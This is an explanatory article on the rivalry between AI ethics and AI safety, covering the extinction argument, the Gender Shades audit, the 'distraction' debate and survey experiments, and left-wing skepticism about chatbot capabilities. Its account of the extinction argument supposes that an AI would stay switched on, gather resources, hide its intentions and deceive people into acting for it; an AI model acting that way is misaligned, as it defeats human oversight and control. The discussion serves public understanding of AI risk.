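# AI Extinction Risk and Social Justice: How Progressive Audiences Receive AI Safety Arguments

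## The two communities and the dispute between them

AI existential risk, or extinction risk, is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. AI safety is the research field and advocacy movement that focuses mainly on this and other severe risks from advanced systems. AI ethics is the field and movement that focuses mainly on present harms, meaning those that AI systems and the industry behind them already cause. Its main subjects are bias, discrimination, surveillance, labour and accountability.

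An outsider could easily mistake AI ethics and AI safety for one field, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson did until he went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022. He then told an audience in Texas that the two communities "despise each other" and compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in the Monty Python film. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, repeats the story and finds the comparison exaggerated, though less so than he would like. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, traces the hostility to a real or imagined competition for attention and resources. Ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from the people AI is hurting today.

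### The extinction argument

The case for taking extinction seriously needs no technical background. Spread over five steps, Häggström's version goes roughly like this:

1. People can build a machine far better than any human at the kinds of thinking that taking power would require.
2. They may do so soon, because an AI that matched human AI researchers could speed up its own improvement.
3. Nobody has a convincing method for making such a machine's goals agree with human welfare, and intelligence alone does not make a goal humane.
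4. Almost any goal gives a machine reason to stay switched on, to gather resources and to hide its intentions while it is still weak.
5. People who share a world with such a machine could therefore lose control of it, and perhaps their lives.

Such a machine is usually called a superintelligence, an AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. The argument doesn't require it to be conscious or to hate anyone. In the standard example, a machine pursues its single goal of making paperclips even though this destroys everything people need to live. Häggström thinks it doesn't need a robot body either, since a system that can deceive and persuade can get humans to act for it.

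Some of these steps have better support than others. Anyone who thinks of the brain as a physical information processor will find it likely that such a machine is possible, since evolution produced the brain by a crude local search and it would be odd if the result were the best possible. The date is a forecast, and the forecasts have changed. Häggström recalls that the most ambitious estimate of 2020, by the analyst Ajeya Cotra, had a median three decades away, whereas by 2024 many people in and around the leading companies spoke of less than ten years. He therefore wants to stop calling one field's concerns "near-term" and the other's "long-term".

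The claims about goals are theoretical. The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence can serve almost any aim, and the instrumental convergence thesis holds that most aims lead to the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have objected that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity should also be able to work out that killing people for the sake of paperclips is wrong. Häggström answers that they confuse facts with values, since a machine might understand human morality very well and not share it. He grants that nobody has proved that a superintelligence would acquire alien goals, but he thinks the support for the idea is good enough that it would be foolish to ignore it. Many of his opponents think they are answering a stronger claim than this.

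The best-known public version of the extinction argument is a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The release also says that it is crucial to address the harm AI is already doing around the world, but the statement they signed doesn't mention bias or jobs.

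The extinction warning drew suspicion immediately. Two months earlier, Elon Musk and many others had signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development, and the signatories of the new warning included the heads of companies building the systems in question. The Los Angeles Times ran the headline *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) and asked in the same headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

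### What a fairness researcher studies

One study from the other field shows how different the daily work is. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested three commercial programs that label a photographed face female or male, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (as Face++). Existing collections of test photographs were little use because roughly 80% or more of the people in them had lighter skin. The researchers made their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden (Buolamwini and Gebru 2018, *Gender Shades*). A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point scale doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker.

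The programs were accurate enough overall to sell, identifying between 87.9 and 93.7 per cent of faces correctly, but their error rates were much higher for some groups.

| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

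Microsoft's program misclassified about one in five darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women were 21.3 per cent of the people in the photographs but accounted for well over half of every program's mistakes. Separate figures by gender or by skin type would have understated this disparity, because the errors were concentrated among people who were both female and darker-skinned. Face++ was most accurate on darker-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru also considered whether the African parliaments had supplied poorer photographs. They repeated the comparison using only South Africa, where the photographs were good and skin types varied widely, and found the same pattern. Error rates there ranged from 23.8 to 36.0 per cent for darker-skinned women and from zero to 1.6 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

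These figures are out of date. All three companies had released new versions by August 2018, and *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that their errors on darker-skinned women had dropped by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and a smaller firm, Kairos, neither of which the original study had tested, misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women respectively. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the follow-up shows that companies could reduce the bias but does not prove that public embarrassment caused the improvement.

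The underlying problem has persisted beyond those products. In December 2025 the British government published test results for the software that police use about 25,000 times a month to search some 19 million custody photographs for a suspect's face. This is a different task from labelling someone male or female, and a false match can bring an innocent person to investigators' attention. The Home Office concedes in its *Summary* (2025) that, at the setting police use, the software was in some circumstances more likely to return wrong faces from certain demographic groups. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* gives figures for a lower accuracy setting, at which false matches occurred in 0.04 per cent of searches for white subjects, 4 per cent for Asian subjects, 5.5 per cent for black subjects and 9.9 per cent for black women. The Home Office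 says that trained staff check every match and that it has bought replacement software that can run without significant differences between groups.

### Origins, money and publication

The fear that machines might escape control is older than either community. It appears in a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. As an organised effort, AI safety goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer without an academic post who around 2000 founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* credits established academics, chiefly the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, with bringing the idea into mainstream computer science. For years most of their colleagues considered it a fringe concern.

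Universities and government agencies showed little interest in AI safety, so the money came from elsewhere. Much of the work now happens inside AI companies. Non-profits do much of the rest, and they rely heavily on donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. The largest such donor named by Transformer is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave more than $205 million to work on advanced AI in under two years from January 2024. (It is also Transformer's main funder.) Another burst of money came in 2022 from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, through his FTX Future Fund. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) says the fund helped push the field's ideas into the mainstream before his exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved.

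AI ethics started closer to universities and investigative reporting. Buolamwini and Gebru built on earlier work, citing ProPublica's 2016 investigation of software for predicting reoffending, a study of face recognition across 100 police departments, and research on sexist associations in language software. Their paper appeared in the proceedings of the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in February 2018. That conference, now known as FAccT, and AIES, founded the same year, are the field's two main outlets, and both peer-review their papers.

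AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Its researchers post drafts on preprint servers and argue about them on the web forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, partly because people who expect superintelligence within a few years do not want to wait three months for a conference. Transformer complains that, as a result, few people outside the circle ever check the results.

Who funds AI ethics is less clear. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 3,555 papers from the two fields but doesn't cover funding, and notes that hardly anyone has studied the ethics community as scholars have begun to study the safety community. This gap is not evidence of independence, because corporate money was present on the ethics side too. Gebru was on Microsoft's payroll when, to her credit, she helped show that the company's product failed black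 women.

### "Harm" and "safety"

The ethics and safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected differ widely in vocabulary. Racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and the lack of any way to appeal against an automated decision appear almost only in ethics papers. Catastrophic risk and hidden "backdoor" attacks on models appear only in safety papers, and almost only safety researchers study how an outsider might tamper with the reward signals from which an AI agent learns. Both fields use the word "governance", but in ethics it chiefly means a way to make somebody liable, while safety researchers tend to use it for a way to keep systems technically reliable.

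Ethics researchers typically study harms that have already happened, affect some people more than others, and can be counted. The worst harm that safety researchers worry about has not happened, could fall on everyone at once, and might leave no survivors. An audit like *Gender Shades* has no obvious counterpart for such an event, so safety researchers rely heavily on forecasts and theory, which ethics researchers often consider thin evidence.

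"Safety" is the more awkward word. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from a simple definition: research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By that definition, Buolamwini and Gebru were doing AI safety research in 2017. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that the definition doesn't match how the field's own researchers and organisations talk. Their narrower usage can grate on people outside the field, who may take it to mean that wrongful arrests are not the field's concern.

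### The progressive audience

A progressive audience consists of people and organisations to the left of the political centre, groups that have little else in common. Liberal voters, in the American sense, are by far the most numerous and have the least stake in the rivalry between research fields. Civil rights groups work through lawsuits and legislation, which are more likely to succeed with an identifiable victim, such as a man misidentified by police software. A loss of control over AI that may come in ten years has no such victim yet.

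Unions represent workers, so they focus first on job replacement, pay and monitoring at work. Senator Bernie Sanders made the labour argument when he called for a pause in AI development in December 2025. In *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*, Bowden quotes him asking what technology billionaires will do "when people have no jobs".

Socialists focus on who owns AI. They can take the extinction warning as the owners' advertisement for their own product, or as proof that firms racing for profit should not be in charge of it. Critical academics, the last group, include much of the AI ethics field and scholars in other fields who study technology companies. They have published a large share of the objections to extinction talk, so their view is easily mistaken for the view of the left. Evidence about Democratic voters, such as a survey, is of very little use for understanding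 the people who publish at FAccT, and vice versa.

### Dates

- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, the book that sets out the extinction argument at length.
- **2016:** Russell founds the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley.
- **February 2018:** Buolamwini and Gebru publish *Gender Shades*.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** Musk and others call for a pause, and the authors of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, a 2021 critique of language models, reply that the harms are already here.
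- **May 2023:** the Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction.
- **Early December 2025:** the Home Office publishes its findings on police face search.
- **Late December 2025:** Sanders calls for a pause in AI development.
- **Late 2026:** Anthropic halts work on its most advanced models for fear of losing control of them, as reported in Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).
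- **2 December 2026:** Sanders tells the Senate that his greatest concern about AI is the future of the human race, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence 'a national emergency' in Senate speech*.

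## The claim that extinction warnings draw attention from present harms

The distraction argument is the claim that warnings of extinction take attention, money or political effort away from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, count it among the three most popular objections in the media. Critics rarely spell it out in full. With its assumptions on the table, it goes something like this:

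1. The attention, money and political effort available for problems with AI are limited.
2. Warnings of extinction use up a share of them that would otherwise have gone to present harms.
3. Present harms are certain and are hurting people now, while extinction by AI is speculation.
4. So the warnings do more harm than good, and people should spend much less time on them.

Most of the debate is about premise 2, but premise 3 matters at least as much. People who think superintelligence may well kill everyone within ten years can accept that the warnings take time away from work on biased software and still think the time is well spent, while people who think the danger is a fantasy will resent even a small diversion.

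Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, also made a moral objection that no measurement of attention could refute, in an interview excerpted in Doug Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She said that low-wage workers, black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe are already at risk. She argued that waiting for a threat that also endangers the most privileged person in the world implies that harm to everyone else doesn't matter until then. This is a good objection to anyone who proposes to wait. It has less force against people who want action on both present harms and extinction risk, and the Center for AI Safety did at least say in its press release that present harms need addressing.

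Premise 2 is the factual part, and it combines four claims that need different evidence. An experiment can test whether the warnings make people less concerned about bias. Testing whether they displace news coverage of bias requires counting stories over several years. Researchers can use hearings and bills to track lawmakers' time, and grants to track money. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. For example, an editor might drop a story about a discriminatory welfare algorithm without any reader caring less about such algorithms.

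### An argument older than ChatGPT

Years before ChatGPT, some researchers feared that worry about imaginary machines would misdirect resources. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace the idea to a 2016 Nature article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. Participants interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also thought that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract from pressing current issues. One of them, from the arts and humanities, said that Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark fill their books with wonderful stories. Such stories make the subject easy to talk about, but they don't show that the greatest risk lies there.

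The argument reached a wide public in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause. Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and their colleagues on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper answered within days that the harms were already here and came from companies' decisions. They asked for rules requiring those companies to disclose their training data.

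The one-sentence extinction statement published in May drew a larger reaction. In June, Gebru told RightsCon, a human rights conference, that the extinction story was a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI, as Swoboda and colleagues report. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted the discussion to return to known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy. The editors of Nature wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", and a week later the Washington Post described the danger as "a purely hypothetical risk". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public weighs improbable disasters, quotes both.

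Nature's editors thought that talk of an all-powerful technology encouraged nations to race to develop it, which helps companies attract investment and makes regulation less likely. They also objected that a small group of executives and technologists was dominating the discussion and leaving out other people with a stake in AI.

Before the British government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park in November 2023, more than a hundred unions, charities and campaigners complained in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most. They objected partly to the subject matter and partly to who was invited, so a different agenda would not have satisfied them if the invitations had still gone to the same companies.

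### The critics in 2026

In September 2026 a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His warning made headlines, and critics responded that such warnings draw attention from present harms. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, defended Coxon against people who were smearing him but held that a constant focus on the end of the world had "made the situation worse" (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, 2026). Marcus accepts that AI carries many real risks but doesn't think extinction by 2030 is one of them.

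Gebru's current version of the claim goes further than the four premises above. She runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, which she founded after leaving Google in 2020 in a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, and she won the Right Livelihood Award in 2026. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) summarises an interview she gave on 1 October. In it, she said that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei market faulty and unreliable systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules that should restrain it.

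Gebru therefore sees the distraction as deliberate. A month later, she told the journalist Gil Duran that in 2015 she had asked Musk whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. Musk answered that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. According to Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she hears a coded message in such warnings and in the open letters of 2015 and 2023 that there will be a utopia if the good guys control the machine and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

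Bender had made a simpler form of the accusation in May, when the BBC asked why AI companies want people to fear them. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports her answer that the companies are telling people to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and labour exploitation.

The motive behind the warnings is hard to test. Gebru told Duran that executives had been intensifying their rhetoric ahead of the share offerings planned by OpenAI and Anthropic, and also that they were now using it as an excuse not to go ahead with them. An explanation that fits both selling shares and not selling them is consistent with almost any event. The distraction argument also doesn't depend on a bad motive. A sincere warning could draw as much attention from discrimination as a cynical one, and a warning meant as advertising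 might not distract anybody.

Some powerful people in the industry also call the warnings a distraction. Nick Clegg, when he was president of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who became the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, calling the notion of imminent human-level AI "a distraction and harmful". Obsolete places him with the accelerationists, who fear that regulation will stifle the industry. Krishnan and Gebru agree that the warnings distract people, but disagree about almost everything people should do instead. Such opposition from within the industry makes it difficult to hold that extinction talk serves the industry as a whole. It doesn't refute Gebru, because some companies may gain from the warnings while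 others lose.

### Three experiments on readers

Of the four claims implicit in premise 2, only the one about individual concern has been tested well. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers balanced each sample for ideology and gender.

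Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

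Afterwards, participants rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures. *Capability* was how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem. *Likelihood* was the chance that it would happen within ten years, and *impact* was how significant it would be if it did. The second study introduced likelihood and impact because the researchers realised that their original capability question might conflate the two. The third study used all three measures.

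If the distraction argument is right about readers, people who have just read about extinction should rate present harms lower. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed those ratings. The last column adjusts for the 69 hypotheses that the researchers registered in advance, since a few of that many would look significant by luck.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
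|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to what the distraction argument predicts, though only the one in the first study is statistically reliable. The exception is in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The third study was larger and found no such drop, but it differed from the second in two ways. Its participants were all American, while half of those in the second study were British, and they rated every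 statement for each type of outcome instead of one chosen at random. The drop was probably noise, but a small effect among Britons would produce the same pattern.

The headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Both increases remained statistically significant after the adjustment, but the 0.31-point increase on the ten-point scale did not. So participants had taken in what they read, but it did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

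The article's title is a flat denial, but in the text Hoes and Gilardi write more carefully that they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction. The more careful wording is better because a null result does not rule out small effects. For impact in the third study, a rough 95 per cent interval calculated from the published p-value runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A fall of that size on a ten-point scale would be hard to notice in politics, but five headlines are also little exposure compared with three years of news.

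Participants also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says people are "much more worried" about present risks. Participants' ratings of capability and likelihood support this, but they rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally, which is surprising given that existential risks include human extinction. The scale stopped at ten, which may have left them no room to rate extinction higher, or they may not have pictured the catastrophe very vividly.

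The study's samples included people of all political leanings, but the main text doesn't report separate results for left and right, so it doesn't show whether progressives react differently from conservatives. The participants were online survey-takers, so the results also don't show how the researchers and campaigners who make the argument would react.

### What happens before the reader sees a headline

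The distraction argument is about limited resources, such as front pages, parliamentary sessions and grants. Rating scales don't make respondents choose between risks, so somebody who gives discrimination a nine can give extinction a nine as well. The questionnaires did include tasks that involved a trade-off, such as ranking risks by impact, but the published test of distraction uses only the ratings.

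The researchers also chose what each group read, so the experiment could not show whether extinction warnings lead newspaper editors to run fewer stories about discrimination. If editors do this, readers would see less about bias even if they were still just as concerned about it. Their concern might then fade over the years, and a survey taken minutes after people read five headlines cannot detect such a decline.

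Nobody seems to have published a count of news stories that would settle whether extinction warnings reduce coverage of present harms. Such a count would track both the number and the share of AI stories about extinction and about present harms, from before March 2023 until now. Both measures are needed because the press wrote more about every aspect of AI after ChatGPT, so stories about bias could have become more numerous while making up a smaller share of the total. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of British headlines about ChatGPT to support the point that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes. That is evidence about tone, but it doesn't establish that an editor who ran an alarming story would otherwise have run one about facial recognition.

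There are good descriptions of the coverage, but no counts. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* describes Geoffrey Hinton's appearance on the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September 2026. He said that an Anthropic researcher's estimate, a chance above 10 per cent that AI wipes out humanity within ten years, was "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied "Wow. Oh my god." In the same article, Bender complains that journalists treat people inside the industry as experts, whether they are enthusiastic or terrified, and put critics in a "sceptics box". But a week in which one story dominated can't show that coverage of present harms shrank over a year.

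Swoboda and colleagues, who are mostly philosophers, address the related claim that extinction talk allows executives to dominate the public debate. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so readers may want to check their reasoning. They accept that executives are prominent but doubt that extinction talk is the reason, because tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their industries, usually by playing down risks. They add that academics, politicians and philanthropists, as well as executives, signed the statement of May 2023.

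The comparison with tobacco shows that rich companies get a hearing whether or not they warn of extinction, but it doesn't show that the warnings make no difference to how they are received. An executive who warns of extinction probably gets a more respectful interview than one who denies that cigarettes cause cancer.

Swoboda and colleagues are less convincing on whether companies steer discussion toward the future. Their main counter-example is Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in February 2024 called biased pictures from the company's Gemini image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. One incident is weak evidence about how companies talk in general. Their argument about incentives is stronger. Deliberately frightening the public would be an odd risk for a company to take, since frightened voters tend to ask for regulation now.

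### Lawmakers' time

The best evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract legislators comes from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024 signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. If extinction warnings had drawn politicians' attention away from present harms, one would expect the opposite.

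These examples are weaker evidence against the distraction argument than they seem. A vetoed bill still takes up committee hearings and the time of staff and lobbyists, which is the kind of diversion the argument is about. The passage of bills on deepfakes doesn't show what else the same lawmakers might have passed in a year without extinction on the agenda. Nobody appears to have counted hearings or bills by type of harm for California, Congress or any other legislature.

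The British case supports the critics better. The government held an international summit focused on severe risks from advanced AI while other parts of the state were buying and using software with known flaws. Swoboda and colleagues defend this focus by comparing it to that of climate summits, which deal with global warming rather than habitat loss because international meetings naturally take up global problems. A union official could reply that automated hiring and firing also crosses borders.

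The House of Lords later sided with the critics. It concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The near-term security risks the Lords had in mind were cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. These harms are serious, but none is the kind of discrimination that Buolamwini and Gebru measured. A legislature that stops discussing extinction may turn to national security before racial bias, or address neither. Gebru seems aware of this. On CNN she objected to treating AI as chiefly a national security issue, and she blamed talk of geopolitical rivalry, as well as of autonomous machines, for pushing discrimination into the background, according to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to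 a National Security Issue*.

Counting how much attention present and future harms receive is difficult because some documents address both. *Worldwide AI ethics* sorted 200 sets of guidelines and recommendations for governing AI into those prompted by problems with current technology, those prompted by problems with systems that don't exist yet, and those prompted by both. It gives existential risk as an example in each of the last two categories. A bill requiring companies to test large models and report accidents would also belong in the mixed category, and a critic and a defender of extinction warnings could each count it as support for their side.

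### Money

Some critics say extinction warnings bring investment to AI companies by making their products sound immensely powerful. Critics also say the warnings draw grants away from people who study present harms. Doubts that the products are so powerful are a separate objection from the left.

Swoboda and colleagues cite the 2024 AI Index, an annual report, which put funding for generative AI at $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 level. They see no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since a product that millions of people tried within weeks would attract both investors and people worried about AI. That seems right, at least for most of the money, because investors who put in billions presumably looked at sales figures too.

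Coefficient Giving's $205 million in grants for work on advanced AI is on record, but nobody has published a comparable total for AI ethics, so the two fields' shares of funding are unknown. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that ethics organisations continued to receive funding and that Google searches for AI ethics had grown or held steady. He takes this as a sign that talk of extinction had not displaced AI ethics. But interest in AI as a whole rose sharply after ChatGPT, so a topic whose searches only held steady might have drawn fewer than it otherwise would have.

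Even a full set of accounts would not show where the money for work on extinction risk would have gone otherwise. Much of it comes from donors close to effective altruism, who typically choose between AI and causes such as malaria or pandemics. If they stopped funding work on extinction by AI, they would probably not turn next to fairness audits of hiring software. Distraction is more plausible where one fixed budget has to cover both extinction risk and present harms, as in a government research programme or a computer science department with one post to fill. No one seems to have studied such funding and hiring decisions.

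### Do the worries help each other?

Some people reject the idea that attention is fixed, arguing that someone who starts to worry about one danger from AI becomes more willing to listen to the others. Swoboda and colleagues argue that anyone who believes AI could end humanity has an extra reason to want legal oversight today, and that rules against current harms may also lower the existential risk. Hoes concludes more modestly from her own results that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

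The experiments weakly support this reply. In the first study, reading about extinction raised people's estimate of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the third study, the increase was smaller and could have been due to chance. The safest conclusion is that extinction warnings have little effect on people's other worries in either direction.

Miranda Bogen's account of her own work is a better argument for common ground. Bogen directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington. She says her organisation has not concentrated on self-improving AI because it works on what people experience now. Yet she told Scott Harris, in Between The Lines' *AI Potential Danger Provokes Calls for Development Slow Down, Regulation*, that both kinds of danger have the same cause. Companies under pressure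 decide too fast, she said, and nobody has time to ask whether a system is worth building or whether its risks have been dealt with. She wants to change developers' incentives to allow more time for safety testing, which would help testers look for both racial bias and signs that a model deceives its operators.

Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be trade-offs between addressing present harms and reducing existential risk. For example, they say somebody worried about present harms might prioritize cleaning up biased and toxic training data, which on some accounts of existential risk would do nothing to reduce it. They call the distraction argument "largely unsupported" overall, but admit that extinction talk could cause *some* distraction, in practice as well as in principle. Few critics ever claimed anything more precise. The two sides still disagree about how much distraction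 it causes, and neither has the figures.

Gebru would not accept the reply even where the remedies overlap, because she doubts that the warnings lead to real oversight. She wants companies to answer for faulty products under existing law, and she sees the executives who warn of extinction also lobbying to regulate themselves. If she is right, public alarm leads to voluntary promises, and the people AI injures today gain nothing. Swoboda and colleagues expect alarm to produce stricter law. One could test this disagreement by checking whether fear of extinction helped pass each new AI law and whether people with present injuries can use that law in court.

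Writers on the Global South raise a further objection, which combining the two lists of worries would not resolve. The paper on the UN's digital compact accepts that nobody should dismiss existential risk entirely, but finds the usual list of immediate harms too narrow for poorer countries. It cites the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered before language models existed. One of its authors has written elsewhere that the existential framing favoured in rich countries intensifies investment in the digital economy, with "colonial injustices as collaterals".

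## Doubt on the left that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous

Many people on the left reject warnings of extinction because they see chatbots as an elaborate version of the autocomplete on a phone. On that view, no later version will outwit humanity, and the obvious explanation for the warnings is advertising. People who see chatbots as an early stage of a fast-improving general intelligence will think the warnings at least deserve a hearing, even if they agree with the skeptics about corporate greed and biased software.

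The technology industry's recent record gives people on the left reason to doubt its claims about AI. The left-wing writer Matt Bruenig told Dan Kagan-Kans for Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (February 2026) that the industry spent the decade before language models fixated on cryptocurrencies and blockchains, which seem "completely useless", at least for production. Bruenig doesn't put AI in the same class, but he understands why others do. Executives have also damaged their own credibility. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, told Kagan-Kans that newcomers hear chief executives say their technology might destroy the world, watch them build it anyway, and conclude that they are either psychopaths or don't mean it.

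### The stochastic parrot argument

Emily Bender has probably done more than anyone to spread the autocomplete view, though her own version is a claim about meaning. Transformer puts the citations of her "Stochastic Parrots" paper at around 8,000. A stochastic parrot is a program that recombines word patterns without understanding them ("stochastic" means that chance plays a part). The argument depends on a distinction between form, which is the words and the order they come in, and meaning, which connects the words to things in the world. It goes roughly like this:

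1. A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous amount of text.
2. Text contains only form.
3. To learn what a word means, a learner has to connect it with something outside the text.
4. Training on text therefore can't teach a model what any word means, and more text won't help.
5. When the model produces a sensible sentence, it is following patterns in what people have written, and the understanding is the reader's.

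Someone who knew no Hungarian could memorise every Hungarian cookbook and learn which words usually follow *paprika* without finding out that paprika is red.

Critics dispute several of these steps. Kagan-Kans argues that a system that predicts text well across millions of cases probably has to build some representation of what the text is about, which would undermine step 4. For example, a program that predicts the next move in chess records will do better if it keeps track of the board. He also points out that step 1 no longer fully describes the training, because companies now reward models for responses that people prefer and train them to work through problems in stages. An agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, can also run the code it has written and detect whether it works. Bender could reply that an error message is only more text. This part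 of the dispute may never end, because there is no agreed definition of "meaning".

Even if every step of the argument is sound, its conclusion is only about understanding. Bender writes that training on form "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". As Kagan-Kans observes, the words "in principle" mean that no improvement in performance could count against the claim. The claim also can't be used to predict performance, because it allows that a model could pass every exam without understanding meaning.

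The claim that AI can't do much follows from Bender's argument only if difficult tasks require understanding in her sense. Chess is a counterexample. A Prospect essay that rejects the extinction warning recalls that IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by number-crunching, and that anyone who called it conscious would have been ridiculed. It also doesn't follow that AI can't be dangerous, because a program that shuts down a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not it understands what a hospital is.

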